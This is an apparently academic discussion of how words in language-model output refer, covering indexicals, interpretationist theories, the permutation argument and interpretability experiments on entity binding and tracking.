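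Congdon points out that one could even switch between two companies' models at every token and probably still get coherent text, and concludes that any thread exists only at the level of single tokens. If so, the two uses of "I" in "I think I am finished" could refer to different things. That seems hard to accept, and a thread theorist can instead count the alternating system as one odd thread, because the conversational history still passes along it.

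The remaining candidate is the *character* that the model plays. Keeling and Street (2026) ask whether such characters have minds, with beliefs and intentions of their own. Birch argues that they do not, and that users project a mind onto them. Beckmann and Butlin take characters seriously because researchers now have evidence of how models implement them. A model trained on the narrow task of writing insecure code can take on a broadly "evil" personality in unrelated conversations. Researchers have also found directions in models' internal states that correspond to such dispositions. Beckmann and Butlin therefore add two options, a character within a single virtual instance and one that persists across conversations.

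However, a character can be short-lived. Congdon notes that a user can tell the model to act as a Python interpreter and output only code, and asks whether the user is then dealing with somebody else. Kaplan's rule is also hard to apply to pretence. When an actor on stage says "I am the Prince of Denmark", we can say that the actor refers to himself and is pretending, or that the play supplies a context in which Hamlet is the agent. We face the same choice when a model writes "I grew up in Leeds" in a role-play.

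A model's "I" may not refer to the same thing in every use. "I was trained on text from the web" fits the model, "I have read the file you sent" fits the virtual instance or the thread, and "I grew up in Leeds" fits the character. People similarly say "I am parked outside" when they mean their car. If a model's "I" varies like this, an isolated reader can often make a good guess from the surrounding words. Chat software also marks which messages are the model's, and researchers can test how models use these marks. But a mark that separates the model's messages from the user's is equally compatible with all the candidates.

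### "Now", "here" and "us"

Kaplan's distinction between the rule that fixes a word's referent and the speaker's beliefs about that referent applies to "now". Suppose a model's training text ended in 2024, and in 2026 it writes, "It is now 2024, so the licence is still valid." If "now" is a pure indexical, it refers to the time of writing, and the sentence is false. The model's internal states may represent the year as 2024, but that doesn't change what "now" refers to, just as a man who believes he is Napoleon still refers to himself when he says "I".

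It is harder to decide whether words like "now" and "today" refer to the time of writing or the time of reading. O'Madagain retells a case in which somebody leaves a colleague a note saying "there's a faculty meeting today". The building then closes for a week, and when people return, nobody can tell which day the note was about, though it still seems to have been about a particular day. Similarly, if a model writes "the server is down now" in an undated log, "now" seems to refer to a particular time even if readers can't tell which. But if the model wrote the same line for a status page, "now" might refer to the time when a visitor reads it, just as "now" in an answering machine message refers to the time when a caller hears it.

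When a language model writes "the file is not here", "here" probably refers to a folder. In "it gets dark early here", it may refer to the town of the person for whom the model is drafting a letter. It almost never refers to the data centre where the model runs. Baggio and Murphy use "here" and "us" to object to externalist accounts of model output. They argue that even if a chain of past uses connects "Peano" with Peano, no such chain could give "here" or "us" a referent. They are right, and this limits what an argument from the history of names can establish. But an externalist can combine that history with Kaplan's theory. On the combined account, the model inherits the character of "here" from the public language, just as it inherits "Peano", and the setting of use supplies the content.

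That reply works only where the setting supplies something. The character of "us" requires a group that includes the agent, so any uncertainty about "I" also applies to "us", and it may be unclear who else belongs to the group. When a model writes "most of us sleep badly before an exam", the sentence makes sense about people, and the model may have learned it from people who were writing about themselves. If the agent is a virtual instance, it does not belong to that group because it does not sleep, whereas a human character would belong, but only within the pretence.

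## Arguments that correct interpretation fixes reference, and what an interpreter must know

When readers cannot tell what "us" or "that one" refers to in a model's text, they usually look for the referent that makes the best sense of everything else the model wrote and did. Interpretationists think a word refers to a thing because the best overall interpretation of the speaker assigns that thing to it, so interpretation determines the referent as well as helping readers find it. On this view, intentions and chains of past uses matter only as far as the best interpretation has to take account of them.

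### Radical interpretation

The idea grew out of a thought experiment by W. V. Quine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* surveys later versions of it. In Quine's original, a linguist tries to translate a language that nobody has translated before, with only the speakers' behaviour as evidence. The speakers say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The word might mean *rabbit* or *undetached rabbit part*, since wherever there is a rabbit there are also parts of one.

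In 1973 Donald Davidson turned this into a general account of meaning, which he called *radical interpretation*. Davidson's interpreter observes which sentences a speaker accepts, and when. These observations are not enough to work out what the sentences mean, because what people accept also depends on what they believe. Davidson therefore adds a *principle of charity*, under which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right. If someone accepts "Es regnet" whenever it rains, the interpreter should take the sentence to mean that it is raining, rather than take it to mean that it is dry and conclude that the speaker is always wrong.

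David Lewis replied in 1974 by giving the interpreter more information to start with. Lewis's interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the state of his brain, and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. The interpreter should attribute to Karl roughly the beliefs and desires we would have if we had lived his life. These should make his actions reasonable, and Karl should mostly be interpreted as saying what he believes.

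Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that this is close to a practical project for AI systems. Davidson's interpreter would have only a model's behaviour, whereas Lewis's could also inspect its weights and internal states. Developers have that kind of access to their own models, though nobody has it to a living brain.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, later concedes that even this starting point is too narrow. Facts about Karl alone would be the right basis only if Karl were a unique being, so the interpreter also needs to know about others of his kind. What counts as a language model's kind is not obvious. It could be other runs of the same weights, other models with similar training, or even the people who wrote the training text, and the choice might change the interpretation.

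Daniel Dennett's version is the *intentional stance*. Someone who takes this stance towards a chess computer assumes that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and predicts that it will do what makes sense given those attitudes. If such predictions are reliable enough, Dennett holds, the computer really has the attitudes, and there is no further question of whether they are hidden somewhere inside it.

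### An ideal interpretation and a reader's guess

An actual person who tries to interpret Karl can get him wrong, so these arguments don't imply that a word refers to whatever somebody takes it to refer to. Lewis asks "how do the facts determine these facts?", and by "determine" he means "make so". He says that radical interpretation is not a real-life task of finding out about Karl. He uses the interpreter as a device for stating which facts about Karl matter and how they constrain his meanings.

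The standards for a good interpretation also don't depend on what anyone thinks of it. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) propose that an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires should make accurate predictions, make them across a wide range of circumstances, and make them easy to derive. We could explain a falling apple by its desire to reach the ground, but this predicts nothing unless we can say independently when the apple has the desire. The hypothesis that a friend wants coffee predicts much more, and its predictions are far easier to derive than they would be from atomic physics.

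People can therefore be wrong about which explanation is best. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, produced its replies from simple stored patterns. Someone who talked to it for an hour might have been sure that it had beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald say this person would have been mistaken, because we can predict ELIZA's behaviour, including its failures, better by treating it as a lookup table.

The claim that an *actual* reader's guess fixes reference is much harder to defend. If it were true, a reader who took "Jordan is not responding" to be about a colleague would make it about the colleague, another who recognised Jordan as the name of a server would make it about the server, and neither could be wrong. Interpretationism avoids this result by requiring the interpretation to fit everything relevant that the system does. It gives little support to a reading based on a single trace, because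 the trace is only a tiny part of what the best interpretation must fit.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that even an ideal interpreter only discovers the referents that a speaker's intentions have already fixed. An interpretationist can also accept that intentions fix reference, but would add that a speaker has those intentions because the best interpretation attributes them to the speaker.

### The permutation argument

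The most serious problem for interpretationism is that there may be many equally good interpretations. For example, suppose there are three files, A, B and C, and only A is corrupted. A small language has a name for each file, the predicate "is corrupted", and ordinary logical words such as "not", "and" and "some".

Now rotate the files, so that each one has another as its *image*:

$$\varphi(A) = B, \qquad \varphi(B) = C, \qquad \varphi(C) = A$$

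On a twisted interpretation, each name refers to the image of its usual referent, so "A" refers to file B. The predicate is likewise true of the images of the things it is usually true of, so it is true of B alone.

| Sentence | Usual interpretation | Twisted interpretation | Truth value on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A is corrupted" | A is in {A} | B is in {B} | True |
| "B is corrupted" | B is not in {A} | C is not in {B} | False |
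| "C is corrupted" | C is not in {A} | A is not in {B} | False |

Every simple sentence keeps its truth value, and so does every sentence we build from simple ones with "not" and "and", because those words work as before. "Something is corrupted" also stays true, because the predicate is still true of exactly one of the three files.

The proof does not depend on the number of files. Let $r(n)$ be the usual referent of a name $n$, and let $E$ be the set of things a predicate is usually true of. The twisted interpretation uses $r'(n) = \varphi(r(n))$ and $E' = \{\varphi(x) : x \in E\}$. Because $\varphi$ never sends two things to the same image,

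$$r'(n) \in E' \iff \varphi(r(n)) \in E' \iff r(n) \in E$$

The trick also works in situations that differ from the actual one, because we can let the twisted predicate be true, in any possible situation, of the images of whatever is corrupted *in that situation*. Suppose B were the corrupted file instead of A. "A is corrupted" ought then to be false, and it would be, because "A" refers to B and the predicate would be true of C instead.

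Williams (2005), in *The Inscrutability of Reference*, proves that the result holds for much richer languages, including those with indexicals. In one example, "Billy" refers to the Taj Mahal and "runs" is true of the images of running things, so "Billy runs" keeps its usual truth value. By the same method, "London" could refer to Sydney. If an interpretation only has to get the truth conditions of whole sentences right, there is no fact about whether "London" refers to London or Sydney.

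A complete record of what a model would write in every situation would not solve the problem if we used it only to work out when each sentence was true. Williams treats this as a difficulty for interpretationism, not for every theory of reference. Someone who thinks that "London" gets its referent from a chain of past uses can reject the twisted interpretation.

### Charity, natural properties and causes

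The principle of charity, at least in Davidson's form, does not rule out the twisted interpretation. That interpretation makes exactly the same sentences true, so the speaker is right just as often.

Timothy Williamson suggested that interpretation should maximise what speakers *know* instead of how often they are right. Cappelen and Dever (2021) retell his example in *Making AI Intelligible*. Alex wrongly thinks it is possible to read character from faces. Alex sees Bea and says, "She is F, G and H", where the letters stand for traits Bea lacks. Someone in New Zealand called Ceres happens to have all three. Alex also says, "She is in front of me."

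If we maximise true beliefs, "she" refers to Ceres, because three of the four claims are true of her, whereas if we maximise knowledge, it refers to Bea, because Alex knows by sight that Bea is there and knows nothing about Ceres. This is the right result, but it depends on the perceptual link between Alex and Bea. A defender of the twisted interpretation could say that Alex knows the same things on either interpretation, since every sentence has the same truth conditions on both. We would have to reply that seeing Bea gives Alex knowledge of *Bea*, which already relies on a causal connection.

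Lewis proposed a different remedy. Some properties are more *natural* than others, meaning that things that share them resemble each other. Corrupted files share a kind of damage, but the things an arbitrary rotation maps them to may share nothing except their place in that rotation. If two interpretations fit the evidence equally well, Lewis prefers the one that assigns more natural properties.

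Appealing to naturalness works well for predicates but less well for names. If we swap only B and C in the three-file language, "B" refers to C, but "is corrupted" is still true of A alone. The predicate needs no reinterpretation, so naturalness favours neither interpretation. A richer language would usually have some predicate that applies to only one of the two files, but exact copies could still raise the same problem.

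Williams also considers an interpretation on which all our words are about numbers. If a natural property is one that we can define simply in terms of fundamental physics, being a corrupted file is not very natural. In a complicated enough world, the interpretation about numbers might do better on naturalness.

The most direct remedy is to require a causal link between a word and its referent. When a program runs a command to open "B", the computer opens file B and not file C, and an interpretation that ignores this is wrong. Hilary Putnam objected that a theory of causal links is just more sentences, and that we can reinterpret "causes" along with every other word. The usual reply is that the word must actually stand in the causal relation to its referent, and that making a sentence about causes come out true is not enough.

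That reply seems right, but it makes interpretationism less distinctive. If causal links rule out the twisted interpretations, much of what fixes reference is what externalists had already proposed. Interpretation is still needed where there are too many causes or too few. For instance, causes alone don't explain why "Peano" refers to a man and not to his left hand, or how number words refer, since numbers don't cause anything. In either case, the best interpreter needs to know which objects the speaker has dealt with, and that information may not be in the text or the speaker's internal states.

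### Cappelen and Dever's theory for AI systems

Cappelen and Dever apply these ideas to an imaginary credit-scoring system called SmartCredit. It gives Lucie, a mortgage applicant, a score of 550 out of 1,000, and she asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the calculation, which runs through about 150,000 connections between artificial neurons, but she learns nothing from it.

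Cappelen and Dever first claim that she was wrong to look for meaning in the calculation. If a short program tests whether 5,009 is prime by trying to divide it by smaller numbers, we can see from the code why the output is about being prime. We usually can't do this with a large neural network. They compare looking for meaning in the calculation to examining a banknote's threads to find out what makes it valuable. They think the answer lies in people's practices and surroundings.

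Cappelen and Dever's second claim is that existing externalist theories are too closely tied to human beings. SmartCredit never points at anything and has no intentions, so it cannot take part in Kripke's baptisms and chains of communication as people do. They therefore look for a more abstract pattern that human naming and machine training might share, and propose that training plays the role of a baptism. Programmers label old cases "high risk" or "low risk", and a scoring function rewards the network for matching the labels. On their view, this anchors the network's output to the property of being high risk.

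Labelling errors and the choice of scoring function can both make it unclear what a network's output is about. Suppose that a programmer labels three people "high risk" by mistake. The output could then be about being high risk, or about being *either high risk or one of those three people*. The scoring function matters because networks trained with different measures of error will make different mistakes, so they might be tracking different properties. Suppose an applicant really is high risk, and the network lowers the probability it gives to this from 0.01 to 0.001. Of two common measures, the Brier score rises by less than 2 per cent, from 1.960 to 1.996, while the log loss rises by half, from 2 to 3.

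To choose between such options, Cappelen and Dever ask what makes one theory of reference the right one for a system. Their third claim is that we should choose the theory that would give us, the interpreters, the most knowledge. This changes Williamson's principle, which maximises the speaker's knowledge. Their reason is that we interpret AI systems mainly to learn things from them.

In their example, SmartCredit is unreliable about people who speculate in bitcoin. Its output might mean *high risk*, or it might mean *a bitcoin speculator, or else high risk*. If the bank never lends to speculators, the simpler meaning has the advantage of giving the bank a good reason for its decisions about everyone else. Without that policy, the bank may know more if the output has the more complicated meaning.

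It seems to follow that identical copies of SmartCredit could mean different things at two banks with different lending policies. Externalists accept that duplicates can differ in reference, but they usually attribute the difference to history or surroundings, not to what the user plans to do with the output. The result is tolerable for a score that exists only to inform the bank, but more worrying for a reasoning trace that developers read to check for misbehaviour. They want to know what the model was referring to, even if they could learn more about something else from a different interpretation.

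### Names that models coin

Lederman and Mahowald test theories of model output with names that nobody has used before. They first defend what they call *bibliotechnism*, the view that a language model is a tool for passing on human knowledge, like a library or a photocopier, and has no beliefs, desires or intentions. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare, because it gets its reference from the name on the original page.

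This can explain new sentences as well as copied ones. A program might take "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and swap in another name from its data to produce "Plato was born in 1564". The result is false but meaningful, even if nobody has written it before, and the program has copied the name from one place and the sentence structure from another. Lederman and Mahowald think language models do something similar on a larger scale. On their view, the models produce intelligible text because their training text was intelligible, and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

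But this explanation fails for names that models coin. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name, and give true facts about the person. GPT-4 chose the name "Marion Starlight" and said that this person took part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald also describe a harder task in which a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts, and describes it using those names.

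1. The new names refer to something.
2. If a model has no intentions, names in its text can refer only by deriving their reference from people.
3. They do not derive it from the training text, where nobody uses "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre and nobody could have named part of a picture that did not yet exist.
4. So either people supply the reference in some other way, or the model has intentions.

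Lederman and Mahowald consider other ways people might make a model's new name refer. Some philosophers appeal to the human feedback used to adjust a model after its initial training, but models without this stage can probably produce such names too. Another possibility is that the developers had a general intention that the model's words should refer. In that case, if one team built a model as a chatbot and another built the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, only the chatbot's names would refer, which seems odd. The user who wrote the prompt might also have intended the new name to refer to whoever the text describes, but the name would seem to refer just as well if a random process had produced the same prompt.

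They then turn to the remaining suggestion, that readers supply the reference, and consider Cappelen and Dever's theory. They imagine a frog that evolves to croak only on nights before rain, with a sound like the English word "rain". A listener could learn about the weather from the croak, so a theory on which the correct interpretation maximises the interpreter's knowledge appears to imply that the croak has linguistic meaning, though intuitively it does not. Cappelen and Dever could reply that the frog lacks the right kind of training or history to anchor the sound to rain. But they would then need to explain why evolution does not count, since they want a theory that is not limited to human ways of acquiring meaning.

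Interpretationism gives a simpler explanation. On a standard theory, people introduce a name by intending to use it for something. For an interpretationist, a model has such an intention if the best explanation of its behaviour attributes one to it, and the name then refers in the ordinary way. Lederman and Mahowald argue that explanations of this kind are often good. Suppose we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, and it then says that Lu teaches students and reads French. We can predict this much more easily from the model's beliefs about Lu than from its weights. Lederman and Mahowald add that these beliefs need not involve consciousness or much intelligence.

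The strongest reply is to accept their account of ordinary model text but deny that the coined names refer. They have some sympathy for this reply, which is less drastic than saying that everything a model writes is meaningless. It is more plausible in some cases than others. We can read the text about "Marion Starlight" as a description in ordinary words, with a new label that adds nothing. But if a user asked for "Tor" to be taller, and the model redrew the tower it had earlier called "Tor", it would be harder to deny that the name refers.

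The Robespierre case also raises a problem for interpretationism. Louis Saint-Just and Georges Couthon served on the same committee as Robespierre and died on the same day, so much of the description fits them too. If only the text passes from one step to the next, nothing guarantees that the model had settled on one of the three. We could continue the conversation from the same point a hundred times, asking each time who Marion Starlight was. If almost every run gave Robespierre, the hypothesis that the model meant Robespierre would predict its behaviour well. If the answers were evenly divided, an interpretationist should say that the name had no definite referent, even if individual answers sounded confident.

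### Logging a model's thoughts

Lederman and Mahowald's case for interpretationism relies mainly on behaviour. Chalmers asks how much we could learn from a model's internals, and sets researchers the goal of *propositional interpretability*, which means explaining what a system is doing in terms of its attitudes, such as beliefs and goals, towards propositions. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough for this, because a system in which *kill* and *humans* are both active might be representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. We also need to know whether the system takes the proposition to be true or wants to make it true.

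Chalmers's main proposal is *thought logging*, a method that would list a system's most important attitudes over time. A short log for a chess program might contain the goal of winning, a judgement with 80 per cent confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. Ideally, the log would also show which attitudes led to which others.

Existing methods fall well short of this. When researchers altered a language model's internal states so that it located the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly there. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower. The change seemed to affect how the model handled certain phrases more than what it believed about the tower. Another method, the sparse auto-encoder, breaks a model's internal states into a long list of features. In a study of Anthropic's Claude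 3 Sonnet, one feature became active for text and pictures about the Golden Gate Bridge, but other bridges could activate it too. Such features also mostly correspond to concepts, not to whole propositions.

A reasoning trace consists of sentences that often state goals and degrees of confidence, so it may look like a ready-made thought log. Chalmers calls such text "pre-interpreted", but warns that it is often unfaithful and incomplete. Reference is also a difficulty, because an entry such as "that one is corrupted" is useful only if we already know which file it is about.

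Externalism makes this difficulty more general. If what a system believes depends partly on its surroundings, we cannot determine its beliefs from its internals alone. Chalmers has two main answers. We can add facts about the environment to the evidence, although it is hard to say in advance which will matter, or we can log only narrow content. A compromise is to use environmental facts when they are available and otherwise fall back on descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here".

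Narrow content is enough for many purposes. A narrow log would contain the same entry for the two identical copies of a model that were about to edit different configuration files, and we could use that entry to predict what each copy will try to do. An administrator could not use it to work out which disk to check afterwards, so anyone who wants to undo the damage also needs the wide content. The missing fact is easy to find in this case. It would be much harder to find if Michaelson is right that later events can help to fix what a name refers to, because a log that was complete when it was written might then not determine what the name refers to.

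### Starting from behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that looking inside a model is the best place to start. Much of the work they criticise uses a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from a model's internal states. A probe that can tell true sentences from false ones does not by itself show that the model represents truth, because a probe that responds to what experts widely believe would give nearly the same results. Similarly, when researchers probed a model that had learned the board game Othello, their results depended on whether they labelled the pieces as black and white or as belonging to the current player and the opponent.

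Friedman and Duede also doubt that probes can tell belief from *acceptance*, which means treating something as settled for practical purposes. A lawyer preparing a defence may accept that the client is innocent without believing it. Both states can guide action and have to be reasonably consistent. We tell them apart by changing the situation, since acceptance varies with the stakes, while belief should respond to evidence.

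They take a lesson from research on weakly electric fish, in which biologists learned what the fish's nervous system was responding to only by observing how the fish lived. The biologists had studied how the fish responded to electrical signals that covered their whole bodies. They realised only after watching the fish catch prey that these signals came mainly from other fish, and that prey produced much narrower ones. They then tested narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

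Friedman and Duede treat the conversation as a language model's environment. Researchers can vary the model's training or standing instructions, the prompt, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. In one study they describe, researchers asked models whether single-use plastics should be banned, then observed whether they chose single-use or reusable utensils. After the models debated the issue or read about it, both their stated views and their choices shifted. The researchers could establish these shifts without deciding whether the models really had beliefs.

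Friedman and Duede are mainly concerned with attitudes, but the method can also help with reference. Suppose we delete the user's remark that File B came from the old server, and the model stops writing "that one is corrupted". This would show that the remark influenced the sentence, but it would not prove that the sentence referred to B, since information about one thing can influence a claim about another. It would be more informative to ask the model to check "that one" and see which file it opens.

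Watching the model open a file also helps answer the permutation argument. A permuted interpretation preserves the truth conditions of everything the model writes, but it cannot change which file a command opens. A model without tools provides no such evidence directly, so an interpreter has to rely on the history of its words and on what people do with its output. Friedman and Duede accept that internal evidence can be valuable too, but they object to treating it as sufficient or as the largest part of the explanation.

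### What makes an activation pattern represent one thing

To use internal states as part of the evidence, we need to know what they represent. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend separating the *vehicle* of a representation from its *content*. (This is not the Williams of the permutation proof.) The vehicle is something inside the model, such as a pattern of activations, and the content is what it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers often use "feature" for both, which makes it easy to think that finding a pattern settles what it represents.

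A correlation between a state and something in the world is not enough to settle what the state refers to. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but nothing in the tree uses them to represent its age. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) likewise argues that a system's states can have high mutual information with something in its environment without representing it. Mutual information is a statistical measure of how much one variable reveals about another.

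The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has proposed three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property:

- *Information.* The pattern carries information about the property.
- *Use.* The system uses that information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation.* The pattern could, at least in principle, represent the property wrongly.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies them to a small network that takes two pairs of items, such as faces, and decides whether both pairs match or both fail to match. One internal variable correlates perfectly with whether the second pair of faces show the same expression, so it carries that information. The network needs the variable to be correct to give the right answer, so it uses the information. In a faulty version of the network, part of the circuit treats two different inputs as the same, and the network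 gives the wrong answer. It is natural to say that this part misrepresents the inputs and that this helps explain the mistake.

It is harder to say when a language model's state is wrong. The forum post *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* argues that the standard for error must come from the system, not from someone interpreting it. If a model's task is to predict the next token, a state that leads it to write a common falsehood may be working correctly. One answer is that later training can give the model other tasks, such as answering correctly, so the same state might misrepresent the world relative to one task and work well relative to another.

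*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to making what a pattern represents relative to a particular task, because we then lose general explanations of how the system behaves across many tasks. It also rejects the third condition. Harding wants misrepresentation to explain why systems fail, but the paper argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. *Use* seems the hardest condition to give up, and by that condition the written "15" in the Catalan program represents five.

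In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose a stricter test for beliefs. A model's internal states should be coherent and work the same way across subjects, as well as being mostly accurate and guiding what the model does. These requirements can help show that a state is like a belief, but they do not always identify what it is about. By the permutation argument, a set of beliefs can be accurate and coherent under more than one assignment of objects.

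Other theories concern how a whole set of patterns corresponds to a domain, as the layout of a map corresponds to a town. Williams and colleagues also warn against assuming there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. Using a sparse auto-encoder, a researcher may find one feature for bridges or several for different kinds of bridge, depending on the settings they choose. Each division might be useful for a different purpose.

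Suppose researchers find a pattern that is active whenever a model writes "that one" about File A. In their examples, A is always both the damaged file and the last one the user mentioned. The pattern could represent A, the last file mentioned, or the damaged file, and it carries equally good information about all three. To find out which it represents, the researchers need prompts in which the user mentions the damaged file first, and others in which a different file is damaged. They also need to change the pattern and see which file the model describes or opens.

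## Experiments on how models keep track of what words pick out

Researchers test whether a model uses a pattern, rather than just containing it, by changing the pattern and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. The usual method is *activation patching*, which copies an internal state from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in".

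1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its internal states.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one state, such as the output of one layer at one word, with the saved state from the same place.
3. Check whether "Paris" has become more likely and "Rome" less likely.
4. Repeat for other layers and words.

If the answer moves towards "Paris", the copied state carried information about the landmark and the model used it. What the experiment can find depends on the prompts. For example, copying from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would show where the model represents the sentence's language, but nothing about landmarks.

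Copying a state from a run with the right answer into a run without it tests whether that state is *sufficient* to produce the answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether the original state was *necessary*. If two parts of a model both have to work, damaging either one breaks the answer, but restoring only one doesn't bring the right answer back. Some models have backup components that take over when researchers disable the usual ones, which makes the usual ones look less important than they are. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patching result holds only for the kind of prompts used to get it.

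### Binding identifiers

Suppose a prompt includes the sentence "Alice lives in the capital of France, and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand." To answer correctly when asked where Bob lives, a model has to connect Bob with Thailand, not France. It can't have learned this connection in training, because these details were made up for the prompt, so the connection must be somewhere in its internal states.

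Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model gives each pair a *binding ID*, a list of numbers that it adds to its states for both members of the pair. For the $k$-th pair, made up of a person $e$ and a country $a$, the states are

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

The $f$ terms represent the particular person or country, and the $b$ terms represent which pair it belongs to. When asked about Bob, the model looks up the country whose ID matches Bob's.

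If this is right, swapping the two countries' IDs should make the model place Bob in Paris. In LLaMA-30B, this swap reduced accuracy from at least 99 per cent to at most 3 per cent, and swapping the two people's IDs had the same effect. Swapping both pairs restored accuracy to at least 97 per cent. Adding random numbers of the same overall size made almost no difference.

The double exchange suggests that an ID works like the number on a cloakroom ticket, which can be any number as long as it matches the one on the coat. This is a small practical counterpart of the permutation argument, since relabelling both sides consistently leaves every answer unchanged. The IDs still have a causal role, because relabelling only one side changes the answers.

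IDs also transfer between tasks to some extent. When the researchers erased the IDs for three pairs and replaced them, the model got 88 per cent right with IDs estimated from the same task, 71 per cent with IDs from a task about coloured shapes, and about 31 per cent with random ones. But Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism, so binding IDs are not the only way to connect words.

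### Pointers in a story

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies how Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers questions about short stories. In one story, Bob fills a container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee. The question is what Carla believes her container holds.

According to Prakash and colleagues, the model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. When it reaches the question, it uses the marks for Carla and her container to find the matching drink, but at first it retrieves only something like *the second drink*. It then uses this as a pointer to retrieve the word "coffee". They call each step a *lookback*, because attention at a later word looks back for an earlier word with a matching mark.

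They tested this with another story in which Carla comes first and fills her container with tea, so the pointer should be *the first drink*. They copied the state at the last token of the tea story into the same place in the coffee story. Copying it in layers 34 to 52 changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer". Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea".

"Beer" is striking because it is not the right answer to either question. It makes sense if the copied state meant *the first drink*, since beer is the first drink in the coffee story. By layer 56 the model had already retrieved the word itself, so copying the state at that point carried over "tea".

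In Kaplan's terms, the pointer behaves more like a character than a content, because the same numbers lead to tea in one story and to beer in another. So a single internal state may not be enough to choose even between two words in a prompt without the rest of the text.

### Three ways to find the same word

These experiments used only two or three items of each kind. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used lists of up to 20 pairs and found that position alone no longer explained the models' answers. They tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families on two tasks, and two of those models on all ten tasks.

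In their example, a prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea. When asked what Tim loves, the model answers "tea". A second prompt says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copy the model's state at the end of the second prompt into its run on the first. The model's new answer depends on what kind of information that state carries.

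| Mechanism | What the copied state carries | Answer in the run about Tim |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair in the list | Jam |
| Lexical | The name "Ann" | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the word "pie" | Pie |

The reflexive mechanism makes sense given that attention only runs backwards. In "Tim loves tea", the model's state at "Tim" cannot contain anything about tea, because "tea" comes later. The model therefore needs another way to find the name when asked "Who loves tea?"

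It is also hard to tell a pointer to "pie" from the answer "pie" itself. To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed Ann's food to cod, a word that does not appear in the run about Tim. Copying the state at the usual layer did not make the model output "cod", which suggests that the state was a pointer with nothing to point to. Copying it one layer later produced "cod", because by then the model had retrieved the word.

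All three mechanisms were at work in the longer lists. In Gemma-2-2B, position was in control for pairs near the beginning or end of a list of 20, but accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers in the middle, where the model often chose a neighbouring item. The researchers summarised this with a score for each item $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i = i_R]$$

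Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the items the three mechanisms favour, and each bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The bell curve $\mathcal{N}$ spreads the positional score over neighbouring items, most widely in the middle of the list. The weights for the lexical and reflexive terms also vary with position. The predicted probabilities scored 0.95 against the model's actual ones, where 1 is a perfect match. A prediction from position alone scored 0.44, worse than treating every item as equally likely.

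In an ordinary run, all three mechanisms lead to the same word, and only patching makes them lead to different ones. It may therefore be a mistake to look for a single state that selects an item. The dog owner who said "This is Fido" similarly had several intentions that would normally have picked out the same dog.

### When things move

In the experiments described so far, each item stayed where the prompt first put it. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) used prompts that put a rabbit in Box R and a sock in Box S, then gave an instruction to swap the contents. The evidence suggests that the four Gemma and Llama models they studied keep the original pairs and work out the effect of the swap when a question requires it, rather than pairing Box R with the sock as soon as they read the instruction.

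In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 *attention heads*, the units that perform attention, were enough to answer 89 per cent of the questions. The full model answered all of them, and random sets of 38 heads answered 34 per cent. One group of heads seemed to select the place to retrieve from. When the researchers changed only where these heads attended, the model shifted strongly towards the object in the newly selected place.

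Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, using probes on CodeLlama-13B. When the prompt included a question about one box, probes of the model's internal states detected whether a given object was in that box with nearly 90 per cent accuracy. But the probes located objects across all the boxes less than 30 per cent of the time. A researcher who inspected such a model between the swap and the question might therefore find only the old arrangement and wrongly conclude that the model had missed the swap.

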